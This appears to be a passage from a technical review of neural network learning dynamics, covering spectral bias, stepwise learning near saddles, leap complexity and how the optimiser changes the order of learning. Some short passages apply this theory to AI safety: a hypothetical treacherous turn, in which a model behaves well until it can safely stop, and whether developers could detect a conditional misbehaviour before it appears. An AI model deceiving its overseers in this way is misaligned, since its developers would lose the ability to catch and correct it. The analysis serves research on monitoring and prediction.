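
K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

If the kernel K(x, x′) is large and positive, a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises the output for x. In the limit of infinite width, with the standard scaling of the parameters, the kernel stays constant throughout training.

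Suppose two training inputs lie close together. The kernel is 1 between each input and itself, and 0.9 between the two. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, correcting each one also reduces the other's error, and the shared error shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If one output is too low and the other is too high by the same amount, the corrections nearly cancel, and the difference between the errors shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The shared error therefore shrinks 19 times as fast as the difference.

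Any pair of errors is the sum of a shared part and a difference. With more training examples, the kernel similarly splits the error into independent components, called eigenvectors. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors and the steps are small, component k follows

ε_k(t) = ε_k(0)·exp(−ηλ_k t).

Here ε_k(t) is the size of the component after t training steps, ε_k(0) is its size at the start, and η is the learning rate. The eigenvalue λ_k measures how strongly the corrections for different examples reinforce one another on that component, and is 1.9 or 0.1 in the example with two inputs. The function exp(−z) is 1 when z is 0 and falls towards zero as z grows.

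Smooth components usually have larger eigenvalues because nearby inputs usually have similar gradients. When an error varies slowly, neighbouring outputs are wrong in the same direction, so their corrections add up. Corrections for a rapidly varying error largely cancel because neighbouring outputs are wrong in opposite directions. If the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them, the components are exactly sine waves. The same formula also applies to the early learning of the optimal constant solution. In the one-layer network with eight inputs and a shared bias term, λ is 9 for the average error and 1 for the differences between inputs.

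The eigenvalues can fall steeply with frequency. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) explains that if the eigenvalue λ_k at frequency k is proportional to k^(−α), the time needed to fit a wave of that frequency grows as k^α. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes an earlier result that α is 2 for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, so a wave with ten times the frequency takes about 100 times as long to learn.

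### An order without jumps

If η = 1, the error in a component with eigenvalue λ falls to 1% of its initial size when exp(−λt) = 0.01, so t = ln(100)/λ, or about 4.6/λ. For components with eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, t is about 4.6, 46 and 460.

| Eigenvalue λ | Time to reach 1% | Error left at t = 4.6 | Error left at t = 46 | Error left at t = 460 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1% | About 0 | About 0 |
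| 0.1 | 46 | 63% | 1% | About 0 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 95% | 63% | 1% |

The components of the error all start shrinking at the first step, although they finish in order. Each one shrinks fastest at the beginning. The total loss is a sum of such curves, so it also falls fastest at the beginning and never speeds up. A plateau followed by a rapid drop, as in stepwise learning, therefore requires a different mechanism.

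If a dangerous behaviour depended on one slow component, a developer could estimate early in training when it would appear. From a 1% fall in that component's error by t = 1, the developer could calculate that λ is about 0.01 and that the error will fall to 1% of its initial value at about t = 460. The developer would still need to know which component to measure, and to measure it precisely enough to notice a 1% change.

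Researchers often plot training steps on a logarithmic scale, which can make this gradual process look sudden. On that scale, each exponential decay looks like a flat line followed by a drop, and with well-separated eigenvalues the loss can look like a staircase. The drops look steep only because the scale compresses later steps. Each component takes about 22 times as long to lose 90% of its error as to lose the first 10%.

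### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the kernel stays nearly constant, which is a poor approximation when a network's internal features change substantially during training. For example, the model with two parameters and output ab has the kernel a² + b². When training starts at a = 1 and b = 6 with a learning rate of 0.01, the kernel falls only from 37 to about 35. When training starts at a = b = 0.01, the kernel grows from 0.0002 to 2, a factor of 10,000. In the second case, the error barely changes at first and later falls quickly.

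Some explanations of why networks learn low frequencies first don't assume a constant kernel. Rahaman and colleagues prove that the size of a ReLU network's parameters limits how strongly the network can express high frequencies, and gradient descent can only increase that size gradually. In the experiment with ten waves, the layers' weights did grow as the network fitted higher frequencies. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) bases a similar argument on the smoothness of the network. These arguments make the order plausible for ordinary networks, but they don't show that each component of the error decays exponentially.

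Part of the disagreement about the frequency principle is over what counts as a violation. *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* (Zhai, 2025), a single-author preprint, analyses shallow ReLU networks on a sphere and concludes that the principle is only a tendency, because some starting conditions reverse the order. Zhai compares how much each error shrinks in absolute terms, which depends on its initial size. For example, an error of 1 with λ = 0.1 initially shrinks ten times as fast by this measure as an error of 0.01 with λ = 1, although the second error shrinks faster in proportion to its size.

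Frequency is difficult to define for high-dimensional inputs. A function of 784 pixels has a separate frequency for each pixel, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Frequency also depends on where one measures it. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 points along a flower-shaped curve and trained networks on waves that ran along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the networks learned fast waves. For instance, a wave that peaks at the tip of every petal varies rapidly along the curve but depends only on the distance from the centre, which varies smoothly with position.

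Text has no obvious measure of distance, since changing one word can leave the meaning intact or reverse it. For inputs made of bits, mathematicians use parities in place of waves, and a parity over more bits has a higher frequency. This fits the difficulty networks have with parity, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its high frequencies. Without an agreed equivalent for text, it is hard to assess the argument that a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it can safely stop, is a high-frequency function.

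Engineers can also weaken the bias, for example when a network has to store a detailed image. One method replaces each input x with many sines and cosines of x, called Fourier features, so that a fast wave in x becomes a simple function of the network's new inputs. *SBS* (2025) found that the kernel's eigenvalues fell much more slowly with frequency when the network used these features. *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) added a mechanism that emphasises different frequencies for different inputs, which sped up high-frequency learning further.

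*On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs* (2024) repeated the ten-wave experiment with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn their own activation functions. Large enough KANs learned nearly all the frequencies at the same time. But *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) found that the bias toward low frequencies returned when successive inputs were correlated, as they usually are in time series.

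### Transformers

Time series are useful for studying transformers because their frequencies are easy to define. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) tested Chronos-Bolt, a forecasting transformer that groups successive values into patches, on signals that combined one slow wave and one fast wave. With patches of 16 values, the model largely failed to predict the fast wave. Models with smaller patches captured more of it. All the models had already finished training, so the result shows what they learned but not the order in which they learned it.

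*Fredformer* (2024) tracked a transformer's training on series made of three waves. When the slow wave was the largest, the transformer's relative error after 50 epochs was about 1% on that wave and almost 95% on the fastest. When the fast wave was the largest, the order of learning reversed. This seems to contradict Rahaman and colleagues, who found that giving the fast waves larger amplitudes did not change the order.

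The likely explanation is that amplitude affected only the target in the experiment with ten waves. In forecasting, the inputs are past values of the same series, so a larger wave also accounts for more of the variation in the inputs, which can give it a larger eigenvalue. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues more generally that spectral bias is really a bias towards the main patterns of variation in the dataset, which are often slow but need not be. *FreIE* (2025) reports that linear forecasting models also show spectral bias, so activation functions can't be its only cause.

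When inputs are made of bits, transformers tend to favour functions with low sensitivity, meaning that flipping a single bit rarely changes the output. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) explains how this can lead them to the wrong answer. Its experiments randomly flipped some input bits but kept the labels for the original bits. The best predictor for the noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true function. Across 3,200 random functions that each depended on only a few bits, transformers tended to be worse at recovering the true function when this gap in sensitivity was larger.

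*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards low-sensitivity functions on long inputs, and reports that this bias persists after training. However, at practical input lengths, transformers did learn a function that the theory predicts to be effectively unlearnable. Both papers are better evidence of which functions transformers are biased towards than of how quickly they learn them.

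Learning speed also depends on details of the architecture. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed nonlinear functions in a transformer with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves for one task, froze them, and trained new models from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, the new models learned two to three times as fast as standard transformers. Most of these gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than the standard one. Gains on English text and computer code were smaller but carried over better. The researchers measured accuracy and learning speed, not frequency, but their results make it unlikely that all transformers learn patterns in the same order.

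There is less direct evidence for language models. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a trained transformer's internal representations become smoother as it reads more context. The proof doesn't cover how training produces this behaviour. Language models learn short word sequences before longer ones, but Biderman and colleagues distinguish this from spectral bias because it concerns the statistics of the data, not the frequencies of the learned function. A model could follow this order whether each stage arrived gradually or abruptly.

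## Why learning can proceed in steps: plateaus and rapid drops in loss

In many networks, the loss stays on a plateau for a long time, drops rapidly, and then settles on another plateau, instead of following the smooth curve that a constant kernel predicts. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) traces the study of such plateaus to work from 1995 that applied statistical physics to small networks. Even a linear network with two layers of weights can learn in steps.

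### The S-shaped curve of a linear network

A linear network multiplies its input by a matrix, so learning a task means learning the right matrix. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the training data link the two. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The pattern that separates animals from plants is stronger than the one that separates the canary from the salmon, because it accounts for more of the training data.

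Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how fast a two-layer linear network learns each pattern. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the patterns don't interfere with one another at the start. Each pattern then has its own pair of weights, w₁ in the first layer and w₂ in the second. The network's current version of the pattern has strength a = w₁w₂, and training reduces ½(s − w₁w₂)². With small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

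τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a).

Here τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, so it equals 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Since both weights change, their product follows τ da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights are equal, which is a reasonable approximation for a small random start, w₁² and w₂² both equal a. The equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The factor w₁² + w₂² is the kernel of the model with two parameters. If it were constant, the error s − a would decay exponentially. Instead it equals 2a, which starts near zero and grows as the network learns. While a is small, it therefore grows exponentially, and it slows down only when it gets close to s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

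a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a(0) − 1)·exp(−2st/τ)].

The network has learned half of the pattern at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a(0) − 1). The rise from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes (τ/2s)·ln 81, or about 2.2τ/s. The starting value a(0) affects the wait before this rise but not how long the rise takes. For example, a network might have to learn one pattern of strength 4 and one of strength 1.

| Starting value a(0) | Pattern strength | Time to learn half | Time from 10% to 90% |
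|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 1.04τ | 0.55τ |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.45τ | 2.2τ |
| 0.000001 | 4 | 1.9τ | 0.55τ |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 6.9τ | 2.2τ |

A smaller starting value makes learning look more sudden because it lengthens the gap between the rises, while the rises themselves take exactly as long as before. With a starting value of 0.001, about 1.0τ passes between the end of the strong pattern's rise (90%) and the beginning of the weak one's (10%), compared with about 3.6τ for a starting value of 0.000001. Learning the strong pattern lowers the loss from 8.5 to 0.5, and learning the weak one removes the remaining 0.5, so the second drop can be hard to see on a plot of the total loss.

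In linear networks, the plateau comes from depth. A one-layer network with uncorrelated inputs learns every pattern at the same rate, whatever its strength, and its error decays exponentially from the first step. It takes 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% learned, the same time a two-layer network takes for the pattern of strength 1. The two-layer curve looks sudden only because a long plateau comes before the rise.

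During that wait, the network makes progress that barely shows in the loss. If the strength is 1 and a starts at 0.001, a doubles about every 0.35τ from the beginning. After roughly 1.2τ it has grown tenfold, to 0.01, but the pattern's contribution to the loss has fallen by only 2%. Someone who knew which weights to measure could see the growth and predict the rise.

On a plateau, the network behaves as if the weaker patterns didn't exist. If it has learned to separate animals from plants but not birds from fish, it gives the same answers for the canary and the salmon, so it partly predicts that the canary can swim. Saxe and colleagues link such errors to the false beliefs children can hold between periods of rapid learning.

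The exact curve depends on a convenient starting point, so in the 2013 paper Saxe and colleagues also tested it on networks that started with small random weights. The task had 32 inputs, each with 1,000 output features. Linear networks followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay because patterns competed for the same neurons. A network of tanh neurons, whose output levels off for large inputs, also followed the curves closely. They warn that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

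### Why training slows near a saddle

When w₁ and w₂ are both zero, changing either one alone leaves their product at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, although raising both weights together would lower the loss. Such a point is called a saddle. Small initial weights start the network near a saddle. After the network learns the pattern of strength 4, the weights for the other pattern are still tiny, so the network is near another saddle. Training that passes near a series of saddles is said to have saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

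*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the timing in general terms. The wait near each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the initial size, but the time taken to move to the next saddle doesn't depend on the initial size.

In deeper networks, the length of a plateau depends much more on the size of the initial weights. If every layer has the same small weight w for a pattern of strength 1, then early in training a two-layer network follows τ dw/dt = w and a three-layer network follows τ dw/dt = w². By these formulas, growing from 0.01 to 1 takes 4.6τ with two layers and 99τ with three. Starting at 0.001 instead adds 2.3τ with two layers, but makes the wait about ten times longer with three. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* reviews results that agree with this, in which the first plateau lengthens as the initial weights shrink, logarithmically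 at depth two and as a power law at greater depth.

SGD's random batches don't seem to remove the plateaus, although some other optimisers can avoid saddles. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the noise from these batches does not fundamentally change the dynamics. They also found that the random movement along a pattern is largest before the network has completely learned it. In principle, the noise therefore carries information about which pattern the network is learning.

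### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham extended this account beyond linear networks by explaining where the saddles come from. A ReLU network with a single hidden neuron can be trained until it fits the data as well as one neuron can. If we copy that neuron into a network of 100 neurons and set all the weights of the other 99 to zero, the larger network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. Changing only a spare neuron's incoming weights has no effect because its outgoing weight is zero, and changing only its outgoing weight has no effect because the neuron outputs zero. But a second active neuron could usually improve the fit, so the best solution of the small network typically becomes a saddle of the large one.

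Fukumizu and Amari found such points in two-layer fully connected networks in 2000. Zhang, Saxe and Latham proved that they also exist in convolutional and attention-based networks, including deep ones. One can construct these points by setting spare units to zero, or by copying a unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the copies. In ReLU networks the copies can also be scaled versions of one another, and in linear networks a new unit can be any mixture of existing ones.

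The saddles are connected by paths on which a wide network still acts like a narrow one. If two neurons have identical incoming and outgoing weights, their gradients are also identical, so gradient descent keeps them identical. A layer of identical neurons therefore keeps an effective width of one however long it trains. Similarly, a ReLU neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Mathematicians call a set of parameter values like this, which training never leaves once it is there, an "invariant manifold".

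A small push away from a saddle can increase the network's effective width by one unit, for example from 3 to 4. Gradient descent then follows the manifold where the effective width is 4 until it reaches another point with zero gradient. If four units are enough to fit the data, training ends there. Otherwise, that point is the next saddle, and the process repeats. The loss barely changes while the network leaves a saddle, then drops as the network moves to the next one.

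So far, this shows only that such paths exist. Random initial weights are never exactly on a manifold, and if many units grew at the same time, the network would skip the narrow solutions. Training stays close to a path only if one part of the network grows much faster than the rest. Zhang, Saxe and Latham identify two ways this can happen, one that depends on the data and another that depends on the initial weights.

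### Gaps between directions and gaps between units

In a linear network, the data determine which patterns grow fastest. Near the initial saddle, the part of each neuron's weights that points along a pattern of strength s grows in proportion to exp(st/τ). Suppose all weights start at about 0.001 and the two strongest patterns have strengths 4 and 1. When the part along the strong pattern reaches about 1, the part along the weak pattern has reached only 0.001^(1 − 1/4), or about 0.006. Every neuron's weights then point in nearly the same direction, so the effective width is about one. If the strengths were 4 and 3.6, the weaker part would have reached about 0.5 by then, and the network would learn the two patterns almost together.

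In a simplified attention model without the usual softmax function, differences between the initial weights of its heads create the gap. The same is true of networks whose hidden units square their inputs. The growth of a unit resembles dv/dt = v², where v is the size of its weights. This equation has the solution

v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t).

Suppose one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008. The larger unit reaches 1 at t = 100 − 1 = 99. The other is then at 1/(125 − 99), or about 0.04, so a lead of 25% has become a factor of 26. If both units grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them would stay the same, and the smaller one would be at 0.8. Smaller starting values also increase the gap. If the units begin at 0.0010 and 0.0008, the smaller one is at about 0.004 when the larger reaches 1. The equation applies only near a saddle, since it would otherwise predict infinite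 growth at t = 100.

The two causes produce different structures in the trained weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham associate gaps set by the data with low-rank weights, where many units are active but their weights point in only a few directions. Gaps set by the initial weights lead to sparse weights, where a few units have large weights and the rest have weights near zero.

### Tests on width, data and initial weights

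The distinction explains why adding heads to the simplified attention model shortened its plateaus, while adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. With more heads, the largest random starting values tend to lie closer together, so the leading head has less of an advantage. In a linear network, the strengths of the patterns depend on the data, and adding neurons doesn't change them.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham also varied the data, giving three patterns strengths proportional to 1, 1/2^κ and 1/3^κ, scaled to add to 1. With κ = 1, the strengths are about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and with κ = 0 they are equal. Reducing κ shortened the plateaus in both kinds of network. At κ = 0, the linear network had only its initial plateau and then learned all three patterns together, going directly from an effective width of zero to three. The attention model still had separate plateaus, as the theory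 predicts, because its heads started from different values.

Stepwise learning can add more than one unit at a time. If several patterns are equally strong in the data, a linear network can learn all of them in a single drop in loss, with no simpler stage in between. This limits how much warning a developer could expect.

A network can learn in steps even if it doesn't start near a saddle. When Zhang, Saxe and Latham gave a linear network large initial weights that pointed in only a few directions, its loss dropped immediately and the plateaus came later. When the number of directions was exactly what the task required, the loss fell exponentially without plateaus. The network still learned a low-rank solution, so a lack of plateaus doesn't mean the network failed to find a simple solution.

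Increasing the size of ordinary random initial weights gradually shortened the plateaus. At intermediate sizes, the steps were less distinct, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, so the order of learning can persist even when the steps are hard to see. Networks with large random initial weights generally don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because they start far from any manifold with a low effective width.

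Whether learning proceeds in steps also depends on the activation function. In tanh networks with small initial weights, the neurons first line up in one direction, as in a linear network. But if two tanh neurons have proportional weights, those weights don't stay proportional during training, so nothing keeps the network close to a one-neuron solution. Zhang, Saxe and Latham conclude that tanh networks probably don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. The close match that Saxe and colleagues found in 2013 is consistent with this, since a tanh neuron is almost linear while its input is small, but the conclusion makes that match less likely to hold for other tasks.

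The largest gap in the theory is in deep networks. The results on saddles and manifolds apply at any depth, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks, and parts of it are heuristic. In simulations, many deep networks also learned in steps. It isn't known which layers of a transformer would gain units at each step, or whether a step might bring a whole additional layer into use. A smooth loss curve doesn't show whether a large model learns in steps, because many small steps can add up to a smooth curve.

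### ReLU networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham demonstrated stepwise learning in ReLU networks by simulation. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) proved it for the special case of two-layer networks whose training inputs are all orthogonal (at right angles to one another). As the initial weights approach zero, training approaches a series of jumps between saddles. Each jump activates one new neuron, and the order and timing of the jumps can be computed from the data and the initial weights without training the network.

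The calculation works like a race between neurons. At the start, each neuron responds to only some of the training inputs. Its rate of progress depends on how many of the examples it responds to are still unfitted and have a label with the same sign as the neuron's output. When all the labels have the same size, the rate is proportional to the square root of this number. The first neuron to finish becomes active and fits all of those examples. The other neurons keep their progress but may slow down, because fewer unfitted examples remain.

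Suppose there are 20 examples with the label 1. One neuron responds to 16 of them and a second responds to nine, with five in common. If a neuron with a single unfitted example would finish at time 1, the first neuron finishes at 1/√16 = 0.25. By that time, the second neuron has covered 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 of the distance. The first neuron has fitted the five shared examples, which leaves the second with four, so its rate falls from 3 to 2 and it finishes at 0.375. Without the overlap, it would have finished at 0.33.

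Town and colleagues tested the calculation on a network with six neurons and 64 training examples. The loss had long plateaus, and the drops came at the predicted times. In the general case, each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining examples whose labels share its sign, so later steps tend to fit fewer examples than earlier ones. In extremely wide networks, where the number of neurons is exponential in the number of examples, learning can take just two steps, one for the positive labels and one for the negative.

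The proof also shows that the sum of the squared weights in the final solution is within a constant factor of the smallest sum that fits the data, so the solution is nearly as simple as possible by this measure. However, real images and sentences are far from orthogonal, and much of what networks learn comes from similarities between examples. The result shows that stepwise learning can occur with ReLU neurons, but we can infer little from it about how many steps to expect on ordinary data.

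For deep ReLU networks, theorists understand the departure from the initial saddle best. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied the direction in which the weights can leave this saddle fastest. Along this direction, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank one, so a single pattern dominates each one. The minimum guaranteed strength of this dominance grows with the fourth root of the layer's number, so it doubles for a layer 16 times as deep in the network. Early layers can be more complex, and Bantzis and colleagues constructed a small dataset for which the first layer has rank two.

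They conjecture that the bottleneck rank gradually increases across later saddles. Bottleneck rank is the smallest number of values that a network could pass through an intermediate stage and still compute the same function. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied training near later saddles, where some neurons still have almost no weight. They proved that these small weights stay small for a long time but settle into particular directions. In experiments, new groups of neurons then became active and the network approached another saddle. They could not prove that this happens, and they describe saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem for deep networks.

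### Stepping stones and leap complexity

The length of a plateau also depends on what the network has already learned. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) studied tasks where the input is a long list of d random values, each 1 or −1, and the answer depends on only a few of them. They compared tasks that are equally complex by most measures but differ in whether they include simpler parts.

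When the target is x₁x₂x₃, the parity of three inputs, knowing only one or two of them gives no information about the answer. A neuron receives a useful signal about x₁ only to the extent that it already responds to x₂ and x₃. With d inputs and random initial weights of about 1/√d, this signal is of order 1/d, or about 0.01 for 100 inputs. The network has to find all three inputs at once from this weak signal, and the loss hardly changes while it does so.

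Now take x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The most complex term is still x₁x₂x₃, but the term x₁ gives a strong signal from the start. Once some neurons respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ makes x₂ easy to find, because x₁x₂ equals either x₂ or −x₂ when x₁ is fixed. Once neurons respond to both x₁ and x₂, x₃ becomes easy to find in the same way. The network therefore learns x₁x₂x₃ much sooner as part of this longer target than when x₁x₂x₃ is the whole target.

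Abbe and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity called the leap. They write the target as a sum of products. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds to those already seen, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, because each product adds one input, and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone.

They conjecture that SGD needs about d^max(Leap − 1, 1) steps, each on a new random example. Each step takes about d calculations per neuron, so the total time is of order d^max(Leap, 2). These estimates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the time grows with d, not the exact number of steps.

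| Target | Leap | Order of steps | With d = 100 | Order of total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | 100 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 | d³ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | 1,000,000 | d⁴ |

A network with a constant kernel can't use the smaller products to help it learn the largest one. The number of examples it needs depends on how many variables the largest product contains, so both x₁x₂x₃ and the longer target require at least on the order of d³ examples. The smaller products help only if the neurons change what they respond to during training.

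In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on inputs with d = 100 values. The target was the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 values, so the successive leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the four terms in this order, and the loss plateaued before each product was learned. The plateaus lasted about d³ steps for each leap of 4 and d⁴ for the leap of 5, roughly as the conjecture predicts.

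The proofs cover only two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, trained one layer at a time, with a rule that keeps the weights from growing too large. Abbe and colleagues' proof that the network moves from saddle to saddle in the later steps covers only cases where the leaps get larger. The experiment trained both layers at once in the ordinary way, which suggests that the special training rules made the proofs possible but don't cause the plateaus.

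One of the proofs shows that if training of the first layer stops slightly before the drop, even the best possible second-layer weights leave almost all of the error. This result applies to fairly narrow networks and to targets consisting of a single product. A developer who examined the outputs of the hidden neurons during such a plateau would find almost no trace of the coming behaviour. The slow growth in a linear network would be much easier to detect, if the developer knew which pattern to look for.

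A behaviour can depend on several conditions without requiring a large leap. Suppose a model should output 1 only if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule can be written as (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8. Expanding the product gives terms for each input on its own as well as for their products, so the leap is 1. A model that misbehaves only when three conditions hold together could have this structure, because misbehaviour is more likely when any one of the conditions holds than when it doesn't. By this measure, such behaviour should be far easier to learn than three-way parity, so the need for several conditions is not enough to predict a long plateau followed by a sudden change.

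Real inputs are also not independent random values. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) cites work showing that learning can be faster when the relevant parts of the input are correlated with each other, or when the inputs vary more in a few directions than in others. In text or images, a single input may also be correlated with the answer even if it would not be among independent random values. The plateaus that leap complexity predicts for independent inputs are therefore probably longer than those in many realistic tasks.

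## How the optimiser changes the order of learning

The theory of stepwise learning mostly assumes plain gradient descent with very small steps, but developers rarely train large models that way. Adam has long been the default optimiser, and Muon, introduced in 2024, is spreading because it trains models faster. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) names DeepSeek-V4 and the open-source project NanoChat as models trained with Muon. It also cites the GLM-5 report, which describes a benefit from applying Muon to each attention head separately. Outsiders can only speculate about whether companies use Muon for their closed models. Researchers can only compare SGD with Adam and Muon on smaller models, because nobody yet knows how to keep SGD stable at large scale.

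### What each optimiser does to the gradient

SGD uses the gradient as it is, so a parameter whose gradient is 100 times as large as another's moves 100 times as far.

Adam rescales the step for each parameter. It divides a running average of the parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient is steady, the result is close to 1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size. Without the averaging, Adam becomes sign descent, in which every parameter moves the same distance and the gradient determines only the direction.

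Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole. In the singular value decomposition of the gradient matrix, G = USVᵀ, U and V hold the directions of the patterns and S holds their strengths. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to about 1, so the update is roughly −ηUVᵀ. If a gradient contains one pattern of strength 4 and another of strength 0.01, SGD moves the weights 400 times as far along the first as along the second, while Muon moves them about equally far along both. Computing an exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates the result. It also uses a running average of gradients. Theorists usually study a simpler version, spectral gradient descent, which uses an exact decomposition and no averaging.

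### Two patterns under spectral gradient descent

Gradient descent slows down near a saddle because the gradient there is small. Spectral gradient descent takes a full-sized step however small the gradient is, so it does not slow down there.

The two-layer linear network with patterns of strength 4 and 1 shows the effect. If both layers have the same weight w for a pattern, so that a = w², spectral gradient descent replaces the usual rate τ dw/dt = w(s − a) with τ dw/dt = 1 until a reaches s. Starting from almost zero, w is then t/τ, so

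a(t) = min((t/τ)², s).

The strength s now determines only where growth stops. At t = τ both patterns have reached strength 1, which is the weak pattern's full strength but only a quarter of the strong pattern's. The strong pattern reaches full strength at 2τ. The table gives the times for a starting value of 0.000001.

| Optimiser | Pattern strength | Time to learn half | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
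| Gradient descent | 4 | 1.9τ | 0.55τ |
| Gradient descent | 1 | 6.9τ | 2.2τ |
| Spectral gradient descent | 4 | 1.41τ | 1.26τ |
| Spectral gradient descent | 1 | 0.71τ | 0.63τ |

A learning rate means something different for each optimiser, so it is more useful to compare the two patterns under the same optimiser. With spectral gradient descent, the weak pattern grows alongside the strong one instead of after it, and finishes first. The loss falls from 8.5 to 4.5 at t = τ and to zero at 2τ, without a plateau. A network trained this way would start to separate the canary from the salmon at the same time as it started to separate animals from plants.

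The starting value also loses most of its influence. Raising it from 0.000001 to 0.001 shortens the wait by only about 0.03τ, whereas with gradient descent the same increase halves the time needed to learn half of the weak pattern. This may partly explain why Adam, which also takes steps of nearly fixed size, made test accuracy much less sensitive to the size of the initial weights in the experiment by Das and colleagues.

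These equations assume that the weights already line up with the patterns in the data. In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) found that small random weights do line up early in training. They also showed that Muon's fixed step size makes the weights oscillate around the solution unless the learning rate shrinks. From very small initial weights, Muon and gradient descent both approach solutions in which the two layers are equally large. In this setting, Muon therefore removes the dynamical simplicity bias without changing the function the network finally learns.

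Dragutinović and colleagues derived a similar result for simplified attention. Gradient descent learns one head at a time, while under spectral gradient descent all the heads grow at the same rate. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task with two patterns, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task needed, while spectral gradient descent activated all 20.

### Effects on the finished network

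When many functions fit the data, the order of learning can affect which one the network ends up with. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images of handwritten digits. Each image also had one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, so the network could use either the digit's shape or the pixel. They then moved the pixel to the position for a different digit to see which clue the network followed.

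The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer, while the one trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier. At the end of training, the SGD network more often followed the digit and the Muon network the pixel. Both clues could still be read from the last hidden layer of either network, so the networks differed in how much weight they gave each clue in their answers.

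On images without the pixel, SGD did better than Muon if the pixel had been faint in training and worse if it had been bright. This fits the linear theory, in which SGD learns the stronger feature first and Muon learns both, whichever is stronger. Learning the stronger feature first helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel. The stronger feature does not always have the shorter description. A rule based on one pixel is easier to state than one based on the shape of a digit, yet SGD learned the shape first when the pixel was faint.

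In another experiment, a linear network had to recognise the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own encoding, and pass the answer to any of seven output layers. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. With SGD, the network also gave the right answers for the other 35, but with spectral gradient descent it fitted the training combinations perfectly and did poorly on the rest. A pathway that serves every combination receives a gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows exponentially faster than a pathway that serves only one. Spectral gradient descent removes that advantage by equalising the update.

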